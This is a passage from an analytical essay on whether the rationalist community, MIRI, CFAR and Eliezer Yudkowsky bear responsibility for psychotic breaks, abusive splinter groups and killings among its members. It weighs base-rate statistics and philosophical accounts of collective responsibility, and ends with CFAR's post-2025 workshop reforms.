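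Snyder's case still makes it hard to blame LaSota and excuse Yudkowsky. If she is responsible for Snyder because he read her blog and took it seriously, then Yudkowsky seems responsible for her, since she read his essays in the same way. Yudkowsky had no more control over LaSota than she had over Snyder, and perhaps less, because by 2019 she regarded his institute as an enemy.

Writers are much more responsible when readers follow their advice than when readers ignore their warnings. On a blog, LaSota divided people into a good few and a corrupt majority, and taught the few not to yield. Yudkowsky told his readers that if they ever found a convincing argument for killing someone, they should distrust it. That reduces his responsibility considerably, but less so for readers who learned from the rest of the Sequences that most people can't think straight and who skipped the warnings.

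## Are such groups and crises more common here than elsewhere?

Thousands of people have read the Sequences. In any population that large, some people become psychotic, join an exploitative group or hurt someone, so some readers would have done so even if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. Forcing debugging on an employee is wrong however rarely it happens. But the claim that the community's ideas or habits produce crises is about rates, and testing it requires knowing how often similar people elsewhere have crises.

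### How many breakdowns would chance produce?

Epidemiologists count new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. In *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, the rate was highest between the ages of 18 and 24, at 61 for men and 27 for women. The rate then falls with age, and most rationalists are in their twenties and thirties, so 40 is a reasonable round figure for a mixed group.

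In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor reported about five crises in roughly three years, including her own. At a rate of 40 cases per 100,000 people a year, we would expect an average of 0.6 cases in three years if she was drawing on a circle of 500 people, and 6 if the circle was 5,000.

If cases occur independently, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution. With λ expected cases, the chance of fewer than five is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24), and the chance of five or more is 1 minus that.

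| People counted | Expected cases in three years | Chance of five or more |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.04% |
| 1,500 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 6 | 71% |

Taylor's five cases are either almost impossible to explain by chance or slightly fewer than expected, depending on how many people she could have heard about. One of the five, the man who went to jail, had only been to CFAR events. If he counts as a case, the total must include everyone with as much contact as he had, and nobody knows how many people that is.

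The answer also depends on where the people live. The EU-GEI researchers found rates ranging from about 6 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 61 in southeast London. A circle of 5,000 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of five or more cases at Santiago's rate and a 95 per cent chance at southeast London's. Rates can also change within one place. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports that southeast London's rose by more than a quarter in about ten years.

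Adele Lopez, who has largely withdrawn from the community, complained in a LessWrong thread (*Adele Lopez's Shortform*) that its leaders had been far too relaxed about psychosis. Anna Salamon replied by listing the full-blown manic or psychotic episodes she could easily remember in the extended Bay Area community, and counted eleven. She estimated that the community had included several thousand people over ten years. If that number was 3,000, chance alone would produce twelve such episodes.

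That may be less reassuring than it looks, because she was working from memory, expected that she had forgotten some cases, and had mostly stopped keeping track around 2018. If she had heard of only half the cases, the true total would be 22, and a total that high would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. On the other hand, at least five of her eleven cases involved a psychedelic or cannabis, and official counts often leave out psychoses that doctors attribute to drugs. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, which puts the rate in rural eastern England at 31 per 100,000, excludes them.

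### Drawing the circle afterwards

A chance of 0.04 per cent is about one in 2,500. There are far more than 2,500 churches, university departments and hobby scenes with around 500 members, so a few of them will have five psychotic breaks in three years by chance. Their members will notice and look for a cause in whatever makes their group unusual. People who live on a street with several cancer cases do the same, including the neighbour who moved away last year in their count while overlooking the healthy streets nearby.

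Taylor's few cases are enough to show that the trouble wasn't confined to splinter groups. But she wasn't trying to estimate a rate, and her cases are a poor basis for one because she started with people who had broken down and then looked for what connected them.

One way to avoid this problem is to count cases in a group that was defined before anyone became ill, such as an organization's employees. At least three people from MIRI became psychotic in those years, counting Taylor and the two other former employees she cited against Alexander. If 100 people worked at MIRI at some point in that period, which is probably an overestimate, the expected number of cases in three years would be 0.12, and the chance of three or more would be roughly one in 4,000.

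This is the strongest statistical evidence against the mainstream, but it isn't conclusive. People are looking at MIRI's payroll only because they had heard about the breakdowns, and the United States has many thousands of employers of that size. The evidence also depends on Taylor's word for two people she doesn't name.

The calculation also assumes that one person's breakdown has no effect on anyone else's, which is surely false among friends who share drugs, worries and sleepless nights. Their cases would cluster, so a run of five is less surprising than it looks in the table, even if the long-run average is normal. This doesn't clear everyone of responsibility, though, because clustering of this kind would mean that friends were influencing one another. That would fit Scott Alexander's later view that ideas had spread from friend to friend.

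Gossip also affects the comparison. Some of Taylor's readers were sure they had heard of far more psychosis among rationalists than among groups such as graduate students in computer science. Others pointed out that rationalists form one large network whose members talk a lot and remember old news, so a member may hear about the breakdown of a stranger's housemate years later. Few graduate students hear that kind of news from other departments.

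Small comparison groups are just as misleading. Lopez grew up in a Mormon ward, or congregation, with one known case, and contrasted it with the rationalists. Salamon found that wards typically have 200 to 500 members. At 40 cases per 100,000 people a year, a ward of 350 would average 1.4 cases in ten years, so we can't infer from a single case whether Mormons are better protected.

### People who were already vulnerable

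Even if the rate is high, the community may have attracted people who were going to become ill anyway. An organiser at Lightcone, replying to Lopez, thought this had to be the first explanation, because people who can decide that there is no God, or that the world may end soon, are probably less stable on average than people who never question such things. The organiser remembered someone at a rationalist event who seemed unwell within minutes, and who turned out to have been in institutions with psychosis much earlier in life. Someone like that may be counted among the community's crises even though their illness began long before.

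In the 2019 survey of Slate Star Codex readers, 60 per cent of the 959 effective altruists who answered had a mental-health diagnosis or thought they had a condition. The rate among the blog's other readers differed by only about two to four percentage points. Most of the blog's readers never live in a Berkeley group house or attend a CFAR workshop, so the high rate is more likely to reflect who is drawn to this kind of writing than what the community does to them.

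The rate of mental illness may not be all that high, either. In a separate survey on mental health among effective altruists, 45 per cent of respondents had received a diagnosis at some point. National figures rarely exceed 25 per cent, but they count people who are ill in a given year, a much smaller group than people who have ever had a diagnosis. *Holding up a mirror* surveyed academic psychologists and graduate students in psychology, and 54 per cent reported a diagnosis at some point in their lives. People with mental-health problems are also more likely to fill in a survey about mental health.

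Most of these diagnoses are presumably for depression or anxiety, which are poor predictors of psychosis. Hospital stays are also different from first psychotic episodes, although Taylor's tally relies partly on such stays. Among Slate Star Codex readers who had seen a psychiatrist or therapist, 7 per cent had been committed to a psychiatric hospital against their will, according to *Do People Like Their Mental Health Care?*. If half of a circle of 500 had seen one, about 17 of them would have been committed at some point in their lives.

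Selection alone could make an astonishing cluster unremarkable, without anybody in the community doing anything wrong. For example, *The occurrence and nature of early signs of schizophrenia* followed 1,400 people who had been psychiatric patients as children or teenagers. Their rate of first-episode psychosis was 171 per 100,000 person-years, about four times the figure in the table. At that rate, the expected number of cases in a circle of 500 over three years would be 2.6, and the chance of five or more would be 12 per cent instead of 0.04 per cent. Rationalists as a whole are not former child psychiatric patients, so the example shows only that selection could have an effect this large.

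CFAR's workshops should be the best place to separate the community's influence from the kind of people it attracts, because CFAR knows who attended and when. About 1,800 people have attended its longer events, and Salamon knows of two manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after one. If "shortly" means within a month, the number expected by chance is 0.06, and the probability of two or more is about 1 in 600. CFAR had also tried to screen out unstable applicants, which should have made such episodes less likely.

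Salamon also offered a control group of people whom CFAR had accepted but who hadn't yet attended a workshop. She knew of one episode among them, which suggests that some applicants were at high risk before they arrived. Both workshop participants who had episodes may also have had milder ones earlier, one of them after reading the Sequences. The other had taken cannabis at the workshop. The comparison can't settle anything with only two cases against one, especially since CFAR was less likely to hear about a breakdown in someone it had never met.

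### Poor, isolated and in Berkeley

The people who joined the offshoots were probably more vulnerable than the community as a whole. Brennan writes that some were rich and stable, but that most were in precarious positions because they had a serious mental illness, had survived abuse, had no job, or could barely pay for somewhere to sleep in one of the most expensive cities in America. Members were also particularly likely to be transgender. Families often cut off transgender people, and a group that accepts them can feel like a refuge.

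People in this position are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of bad groups inside and outside the rationalist community, told Brennan that the same organisation can be very good for one person and very bad for another. In her experience, a major difference is whether the person feels secure enough to push back or leave.

Salamon likewise thought that many of the worst episodes had happened at the edges of the community, in group houses where most people had no job. A commenter from the community around Vienna was astonished that such houses existed. The commenter said that everyone in the Vienna community was a student or had a job, and that when one member was unhappy as a nurse, the others told him to learn programming, which he did.

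Rationalists in Vienna have read the same Sequences, so the ideas alone can't explain the difference. Lopez blames the Bay Area's rents and the size of its scene. Lopez gives the example of a newcomer who moves there to become a programmer and takes the only room they can afford. Six months later, they haven't applied for any jobs, and a housemate is offering them LSD as a cure for procrastination. Lopez thinks this person would have been fine in Vienna.

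That's plausible, but the people who move across the world to be near MIRI are also likely to be the most committed and perhaps the least settled. Vienna's group is so small that it would probably have had no psychotic breaks whatever its members believed.

### The cultic milieu

In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell suggested that scholars should study the setting cults come from rather than individual cults. Individual cults tend to be small and to fall apart quickly, but new ones keep appearing. He thought this was because they grow out of a lasting "cultic milieu", a loose world of magazines, lectures and acquaintances whose members share an interest in ideas that the authorities reject. These members are seekers who move easily from one rejected idea to the next.

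Brennan applied this to rationalists in 2022, arguing that they share the personality of people in the traditional milieu, though they fall outside it because they read economists and historians instead of reading about flying saucers. Brennan thinks both groups distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves and enjoy knowing what others don't. Brennan had long wondered why people who were supposedly learning to think well kept turning to chakras, demons, traditional Catholicism or the far right. One would expect this if they came for the forbidden knowledge and only happened to find some that was true.

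Some rationalists have drifted this way. The New Atlantis describes a scene of "postrationalists", disillusioned former rationalists and effective altruists, one of whom wears an owl of Minerva round his neck and bracelets that stand for Odin's ravens. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, about 13 per cent of respondents said they belonged at least partly to this scene or to its festival, Vibecamp. But people who have left rationalism entirely don't answer LessWrong surveys, so this figure is weak evidence of how common the drift is.

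Campbell's idea explains the offshoots' strange beliefs better than it explains the harm. Most people who believe in astrology don't hold ten-hour interrogations or fight the police. The idea is also a weak defence of the mainstream, because in his account the milieu produces cults by introducing seekers to one another and keeping unusual ideas in circulation. If the rationalist community is such a milieu, then LessWrong and the parties in Berkeley help produce new groups, even if the people who run them don't want that.

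### Who wrote the invitation?

Selection also seems to excuse the community less if the community itself attracted these people. According to Salamon, the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* sent a huge signal that people should come if they wanted their lives to mean something, because everything else was meaningless. Many came, and she thinks almost nobody felt responsible for them. The *Harry Potter* story was still the largest source of new LessWrong users in the 2023 survey. Brennan notes that early rationalist writing, including this story, focused on a lone hero who defies an uncaring world.

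Brennan goes further and suggests that people who arrive through the Sequences often want to be in a cult. They want a trustworthy authority who won't exploit them but will remake their thinking and then give them a part in saving humanity. Instead they find ordinary people whose mental techniques are no better than what an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook teach. The established community disappoints them, and someone like Brent Dill may seem to offer what they wanted.

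I expect a university or a software company to attract far fewer people who hope to be transformed, because neither promises that. So even if a high rate of crises were entirely due to selection, the community could still be partly responsible for it.

Lopez makes a related point with a martial arts school. Suppose several students tear a knee ligament, and the instructor remarks that students like his are prone to such injuries. He may be right, but a good instructor would find out which exercises were involved, warn the students, teach them to strengthen the right muscles and throw out anyone encouraging dangerous moves. Lopez thinks the community behaved like the instructor who only made the remark. Salamon disagrees about the workshops, because CFAR warned applicants with a psychiatric history, trained its staff to spot early signs of a crisis, and about once every three workshops took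 someone aside to advise more sleep or fewer classes. But she accepts that she had hardly thought to ask how CFAR's wider cultural influence affected the rate of crises.

Some evidence also suggests that the influence is benign for most people. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* cites a large 2022 survey in which most respondents called effective altruism neutral or good for their mental health. However, people whom the movement had badly harmed were less likely to be around to answer, and a movement can be good for most of its members but dangerous for a few.

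### Counting groups

It's even harder to say whether rationalists form an unusual number of high-demand groups. The best available numbers are old. Stark (1979), in *Cults of America*, mapped 501 groups from an encyclopedia of American religions and found that a third were in California. The state had about 23 million people, so it had roughly seven groups per million. Nevada and New Mexico had higher rates. At California's rate, a community of 5,000 would have 0.04 groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen among rationalists, well over a hundred times as many.

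But most Californians in 1979 were never going to join a cult, just as most Californians now will never read LessWrong. If only one in a hundred belonged to Campbell's milieu, those 230,000 seekers would account for all the state's groups, and 5,000 of them would have between three and four, which is close to Brennan's figure. Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is right. If the true share was one in ten, 5,000 seekers would have only a tenth as many groups.

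The two lists also differ in what they include. An encyclopedia of religions would probably have missed a desert camp run by one man and his friends, so Stark must be undercounting by Brennan's standard. Brennan's half a dozen includes groups that seem to have held bad opinions but done no other harm. It also covers more than a decade, whereas an encyclopedia lists what its editor could find at one time. Both lists draw heavily on California, which had a remarkable number of such groups before Yudkowsky was born. A fair comparison would be between the Bay Area's rationalists and its meditation centres, start-ups and other Burning Man camps, and nobody seems to have made one.

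### Are rationalists just more interesting?

Brennan's interviewee suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. Abuse, bad workplaces and even murder are common enough, but attract more attention when they come with an elaborate philosophy.

Murder is a useful test because the police count it everywhere, but the result again depends on whether one counts LaSota's circle or the community around it. Americans commit about six homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 5,000 average Americans would commit about three in ten years. If prosecutors prove every pending murder charge over the deaths of Lind, the Zajkos and Maland, LaSota's associates will have killed four people, which is barely above the national average for a community of 5,000. But most rationalists are educated professionals, who kill far less often than average. A circle of about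 a dozen people would be expected to commit fewer than 0.01 homicides in ten years, even at the national rate.

The interviewee is clearly right about attention. Magazines rarely run long articles about abusive restaurant managers, and restaurant staff rarely publish 10,000-word accounts of what happened to them. As far as we can tell from the figures, the remark may well be true of psychotic breaks across the wider community. It's less convincing for MIRI's staff, and there is too little evidence to say whether it's true of high-demand groups.

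Equal rates would show only that the community hadn't added to the number of people harmed. Some of Dill's followers might otherwise have joined an abusive church and been harmed there, but rationalist ideas would still have shaped the harm that did occur.

CFAR could gather better evidence by taking everyone it accepted for a workshop in, say, 2015 and 2016, including those who cancelled, and asking them all the same questions about the following years. Choosing the list in advance would prevent anyone from defining the group to fit the known cases. The hard part would be getting honest answers, since people may have reason to hide an episode. One person in Lopez's thread knew people who had been stable for years after a single episode and still had trouble getting grants or jobs because of it.

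## By what standard can a loose community be held responsible?

Better figures could show whether rationalist ideas or habits caused some of the harm, but not whether anyone was to blame, because people sometimes cause harm innocently and sometimes neglect a duty without causing harm. In arguments about the offshoots, "responsible" has at least four meanings, and each needs its own test.

| What "responsible" means | Test | Example |
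|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the harm | Would it have been less likely, or less bad, without them? | A shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife, and the buyer stabs someone |
| Is to blame for it | Could they have foreseen it, and could they have acted differently at a reasonable cost? | A man lends a knife to a friend who has just threatened a neighbour |
| Failed in an office | Did they hold a post that made this their job, and do it worse than a competent person would? | A night guard sleeps through his shift, even if nobody breaks in |
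| Must help prevent a recurrence | Do they take part in whatever keeps producing the harm, and can they help change it? | A new owner takes over a factory with a dangerous machine |

Contributing to a harm is a very low standard for responsibility. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines a victim trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. In purely causal terms, every pair of people who didn't lift it is equally involved in the death. But most of us would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly didn't.

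Blame therefore depends on what people could have known and done. The philosopher Virginia Held illustrated the first condition with two examples in her 1970 paper on whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible, which Schmid (2016) recounts in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. Someone who throws an explosive through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he thought the house was empty, but someone who unknowingly sets off a bomb by ringing a doorbell is not. The thrower could have found out that his act might kill, so his ignorance is a poor excuse. CFAR's ignorance of Brent Dill's past is a fairly poor excuse too, because a search for his old writing might have revealed it.

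The second condition is control. Nate Soares could control what he told Jessica Taylor about AI, and he and his colleagues could have relaxed MIRI's secrecy policy, but he couldn't control whether she took a psychedelic after she left.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury its product caused even if it was not at fault. Petersson notes that courts usually still require the harm to have been foreseeable and the causal chain to be short, and that the purpose is mostly compensation and prevention. A community could adopt a similar rule. For example, CFAR could offer to pay for treatment if someone had a breakdown at a workshop, without deciding who was at fault.

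### Organisations that can make decisions

In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can be a moral agent in its own right because it has a structure for making decisions, which a lynch mob lacks. That structure includes positions, lines of authority, and rules about when a choice counts as the corporation's own.

MIRI and CFAR pass French's test easily. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists CFAR's four founders, its president and its board as of 2022. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that Anna Salamon replaced Julia Galef as president at the end of 2016, and that Pete Michaud replaced Salamon as executive director. So one can ask who had the authority to make a particular decision and whether they used it well.

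An organisation can also be more clearly at fault than some of the people in it. In Dill's case, the disputes council knew the allegations and CFAR's leaders had the power to ban him. The leaders have a partial excuse, but CFAR as a whole had both the information and the power to act on it.

"The rationalists" can't make a decision in this way. Petersson draws on a puzzle, studied by the philosopher Philip Pettit and others, that shows why a decision procedure matters. Suppose three friends run a meetup and someone accuses a guest of abuse. The first friend believes the accusation but thinks it's none of the meetup's business. The second thinks abuse would justify a ban but doesn't believe the accusation. The third believes it and wants a ban. Two believe the accusation and two think abuse would justify a ban, but only one wants to ban the guest. So they ban him if they vote on the two questions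 separately, but not if they vote on the ban itself.

Until the friends agree on a rule, nobody can say what the group has decided, even if they know everything each friend thinks. The rationalist community has thousands of members and no such rule. The community never decided to welcome Dill, and blaming "the rationalists" for welcoming him also blames people who had never heard of him. Petersson makes the same objection to blaming "Germans" or "men" as a category. Something has to link the members to the harm, such as a shared attitude that explains it.

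### Strangers in a subway car

Held thought that unorganised people could sometimes be responsible together. Her best-known example is a few strangers in a subway car who watch one person attack another and do nothing. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies her argument to passengers who failed to stop an attack on a woman. The woman obviously needed help, the passengers could have given it without obvious danger, and none of them would have objected to the others' helping. Held thought that when it's less clear what to do, the strangers may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

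Schmid objects that Held spreads the responsibility over everyone present. If a passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, and they all look away, the group has still failed, but she has done nothing wrong. Schmid thinks a failure belongs to the group only if its members are aware of the situation together, so someone who has noticed the danger should first make sure that the others have noticed it too.

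This fits the history of Leverage well. Many rationalists had heard something odd about it, but few knew how much others knew. BayAreaHuman wrote a post in 2021 to draw everyone's attention to the same information. By Schmid's standard, BayAreaHuman did what a good passenger should do, though about two years after the original organisation dissolved.

Held's argument applies to people who knew about a particular danger and could have done something about it, so it doesn't cover a student in Vienna who has read the Sequences. The argument is also weaker in Michael Vassar's case than in Dill's, because reasonable people disagreed about whether Vassar was dangerous. The most one could ask of them was to set up a fair way to decide, and some tried.

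### Sharing a duty without sharing the blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asks what shoppers owe to the people who sew their clothes in sweatshops. A shopper hasn't mistreated anyone, and nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular shirt. But shoppers, retailers and factory owners all take part in a system that predictably harms workers, and Young argues that they share a duty to change it. This duty is forward-looking, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. Those with more power over the system bear more of the duty.

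Young was writing about much larger injustices, in which ordinary, accepted behaviour puts whole categories of people at risk. She also didn't want her approach to replace blame. A factory boss who beats workers is guilty in the usual way, and so is a camp leader who abuses his partners.

Young's approach is more useful for problems that nobody in particular created, such as newcomers arriving in Berkeley with no job and the belief that only AI work matters. A person who tells one friend that other careers are pointless does little harm, but a newcomer who hears it from everyone may come to believe it. On her view, the funders and the people who run LessWrong should do more about this than an occasional commenter. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, had given CFAR over $3.5 million by 2022, and a funder on that scale could easily have asked for an outside review.

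Young also thinks victims share the duty, because they know the system best and have the strongest interest in changing it. That seems harsh on someone like Zoe Curzi, who found it very hard to write about Leverage. But Young adds that workers who can't safely organise need others to support them and publicise their complaints.

She gives a practical reason for talking less about blame. People who feel accused tend to look for somebody else to accuse, and when several parties contributed, they can always find someone. Much of the 2021 argument over MIRI, CFAR and Vassar followed this pattern. Scott Alexander may have been right about Vassar, but naming him gave readers less reason to ask what MIRI should change.

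### When readers go further than the author

An author can foresee that some readers will misuse a book, even if the author can't tell which ones. If 100,000 people read it and one in 10,000 uses it to justify hurting someone, the author should expect about ten such readers. The same is true of the Gospels and of most books about revolution, so foreseeing a few bad readers can't be enough for blame. Blame depends more on whether the author invited the harmful step, could have discouraged it without giving up the point of the book, and spoke up after learning of the misuse.

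Eliezer Yudkowsky does fairly well by this standard on violence. He told readers in 2008 not to murder even for the good of the tribe, and anyone who used his decision theory to justify killing had to ignore that advice.

Yudkowsky is harder to defend on what Brennan calls the community's "marketing", the Sequences' implicit promise that learning to think well will transform a reader's life. Brennan says this isn't true, but a reader who moves to Berkeley expecting it hasn't misread the Sequences. Yudkowsky is therefore more responsible for readers who believed the promise than for those who became violent, although their disappointment is a much smaller harm and it was others who exploited it.

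His conduct since then counts in his favour. Brennan says he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation, and stays out of community-building efforts. This makes it hard to accuse him of leading anyone into a high-demand group. But staying out of community building is a poor way to prevent a recurrence, and few people could warn as many of these readers as he could. He seems to accept some duty of this kind, since he wrote in 2026 that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave.

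### What the critics and insiders are claiming

Max Read's charge that the rationalist programme generates "potential cult subjects" is about contribution. His comparisons of rationalism with Scientology, the 1970s self-improvement course est and the Manson Family sound like blame, but he doesn't try to show that anyone at LessWrong foresaw the danger or could have avoided it. He also says he lacks the patience to resolve the dispute between Taylor and Alexander.

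In *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Leslie (2025) says it is "not accidental" that some splinter groups became dysfunctional. He means that rationalist principles become dangerous when a tight-knit, isolated group attaches them to harmful ideas. This is also a claim about contribution, since an outcome can have a regular cause without being anyone's fault.

The most specific accusations appeared in Bloomberg in 2023. In the passages Read quotes, five women accuse men in the community of sexual assault or misconduct. Women who went to the police or to community mediators said that others labelled them troublemakers and ostracised them, while the men were protected. If this is true, the mediators failed in their duty and some of the people around them are also to blame, whether or not rationalist ideas ever produced a cult.

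In *The Rationality Trap* (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls Yudkowsky the community's leader, while Brennan describes him as distant from it. They may only be using "leader" differently. Yudkowsky has more influence than anyone else in the community, but he holds no post from which he could run it. Weiss-Blatt also questions whether people with these problems should be trusted on AI. That is a question about credibility, and the answer depends more on their arguments about AI than on how they treated one another.

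Alexander and Read also disagree less than they seem to. Alexander traced most of the breakdowns to Vassar's circle and the Zizians, while Read thinks rationalism makes people easy for such circles to recruit, and both could be right.

Taylor and Alexander disagree about the main cause of the same breakdowns. Neither was mainly trying to assign blame at first, though Taylor came closer to it in her second post. She told Brennan that some rationalists aren't smart enough to reach good conclusions once they start thinking for themselves.

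Salamon has accepted blame for her own conduct at CFAR, but she explains the Zizians mostly by their ambitions. Leslie quotes her telling the *New York Times* that LaSota and her friends had hoped to be "main characters", found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the community contributed, since people seldom arrive with that hope unless somebody has told them a story with heroes in it.

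### CFAR's changes since 2025

In the autumn of 2025, after being almost inactive for about five years, CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin in January 2026. It advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It also asked everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home.

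In a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Salamon, who led the organisation for much of its history, explained what she thought had been wrong with the old workshops. She had been frightened about AI all the time, and had judged guests largely by whether they might work on AI safety, give money or spread rationalist culture. Instructors had claimed more authority than they deserved. She now fears that guests who practise deferring to an instructor about "what weird things to do with their minds" may later defer to someone running a cult, and she adds that she speaks from experience. She is therefore admitting that CFAR may have contributed to the high-demand groups.

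All of CFAR's instructors are now part-time. Many of the old staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and some depended on CFAR for their income and their sense of purpose. The move to part-time work is probably the most valuable change, because CFAR's own staff suffered the forced debugging that Salamon has admitted to, and people with another job can leave more easily. CFAR has also stopped telling staff and guests that their sacrifices will help with AI. It may lose donations as a result, since most used to come from people who hoped CFAR would help with AI. Salamon says she will close CFAR rather than go back to the old approach.

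She is open about the limits of the changes. Safety matters to CFAR but isn't its top priority, and she might still invite Vassar to a reunion, though not to an introductory workshop.

Duncan Sabien, the former CFAR employee, commented under the first announcement that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said some staff, including several who had returned, often put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests. He thought this hadn't been a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants, and he declined to give details. Salamon denied the accusation, saying she had felt a duty of care throughout and had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety work. The mistakes she accepts concern how CFAR shaped the wider community's thinking.

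Sabien and Salamon disagree about whether CFAR's staff did their jobs properly, so distinguishing between senses of "responsible" will not reconcile them. Another former colleague described a case somewhere in between. At workshops that openly recruited for MIRI, staff had deep personal conversations with participants and later met and decided fairly quickly whom to select. About a quarter of the programme was circling. He thought the staff had handled the tension between personal conversation and recruitment well, and he knew of nobody they had exploited. Most employers would still keep interviews separate from anything that resembles therapy.

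### Has anyone checked whether the changes work?

Nobody seems to have evaluated CFAR's changes independently. Salamon's evidence from the November pilot is encouraging but informal. Instructors felt relaxed around the guests and enjoyed reading the exit surveys. The guests' favourite activity was taking turns helping each other with a project for ten minutes at a time, though similar sessions had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked.

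We can't learn much about rare harms from a few good workshops. If Sabien is right that 5 per cent of guests had reason to complain, more than a quarter of 25-person workshops would include no such guest. Psychotic episodes are rarer still. At the rate Salamon has reported for CFAR's longer events, CFAR would have to run about 36 workshops of 25 people to expect one. Exit surveys also come too early to show whether someone starts deferring to a bad leader two years later.

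Brennan's recommendations are just as untested. Brennan advises people to have several friends who aren't rationalists and to choose projects where something outside the group shows whether the work is succeeding. Before accepting what everyone around them believes, they should check the argument themselves or ask someone they didn't meet through the group. People with nowhere else to go should be especially careful about joining a high-demand group. This is the hardest advice to follow, because having nowhere else to go is often why people join.

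Brennan suggests that the community give newcomers realistic expectations, including about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and consider whether more of them could get the support they need. Individuals can act on Brennan's personal advice immediately, but supporting newcomers is no one's job in particular. Like Held's passengers, rationalists would first have to organise themselves, or one of their institutions would have to take on the job.

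CFAR has asked for ideas about what data to collect. One commenter proposed that several rationality groups give everyone who attends the same survey, with ordinary blog meetups as a comparison, to find out whether any of the groups made people more rational. The survey could also ask how many close friends people have outside the community and whether they could afford to leave their job or house, and then ask again two years later.
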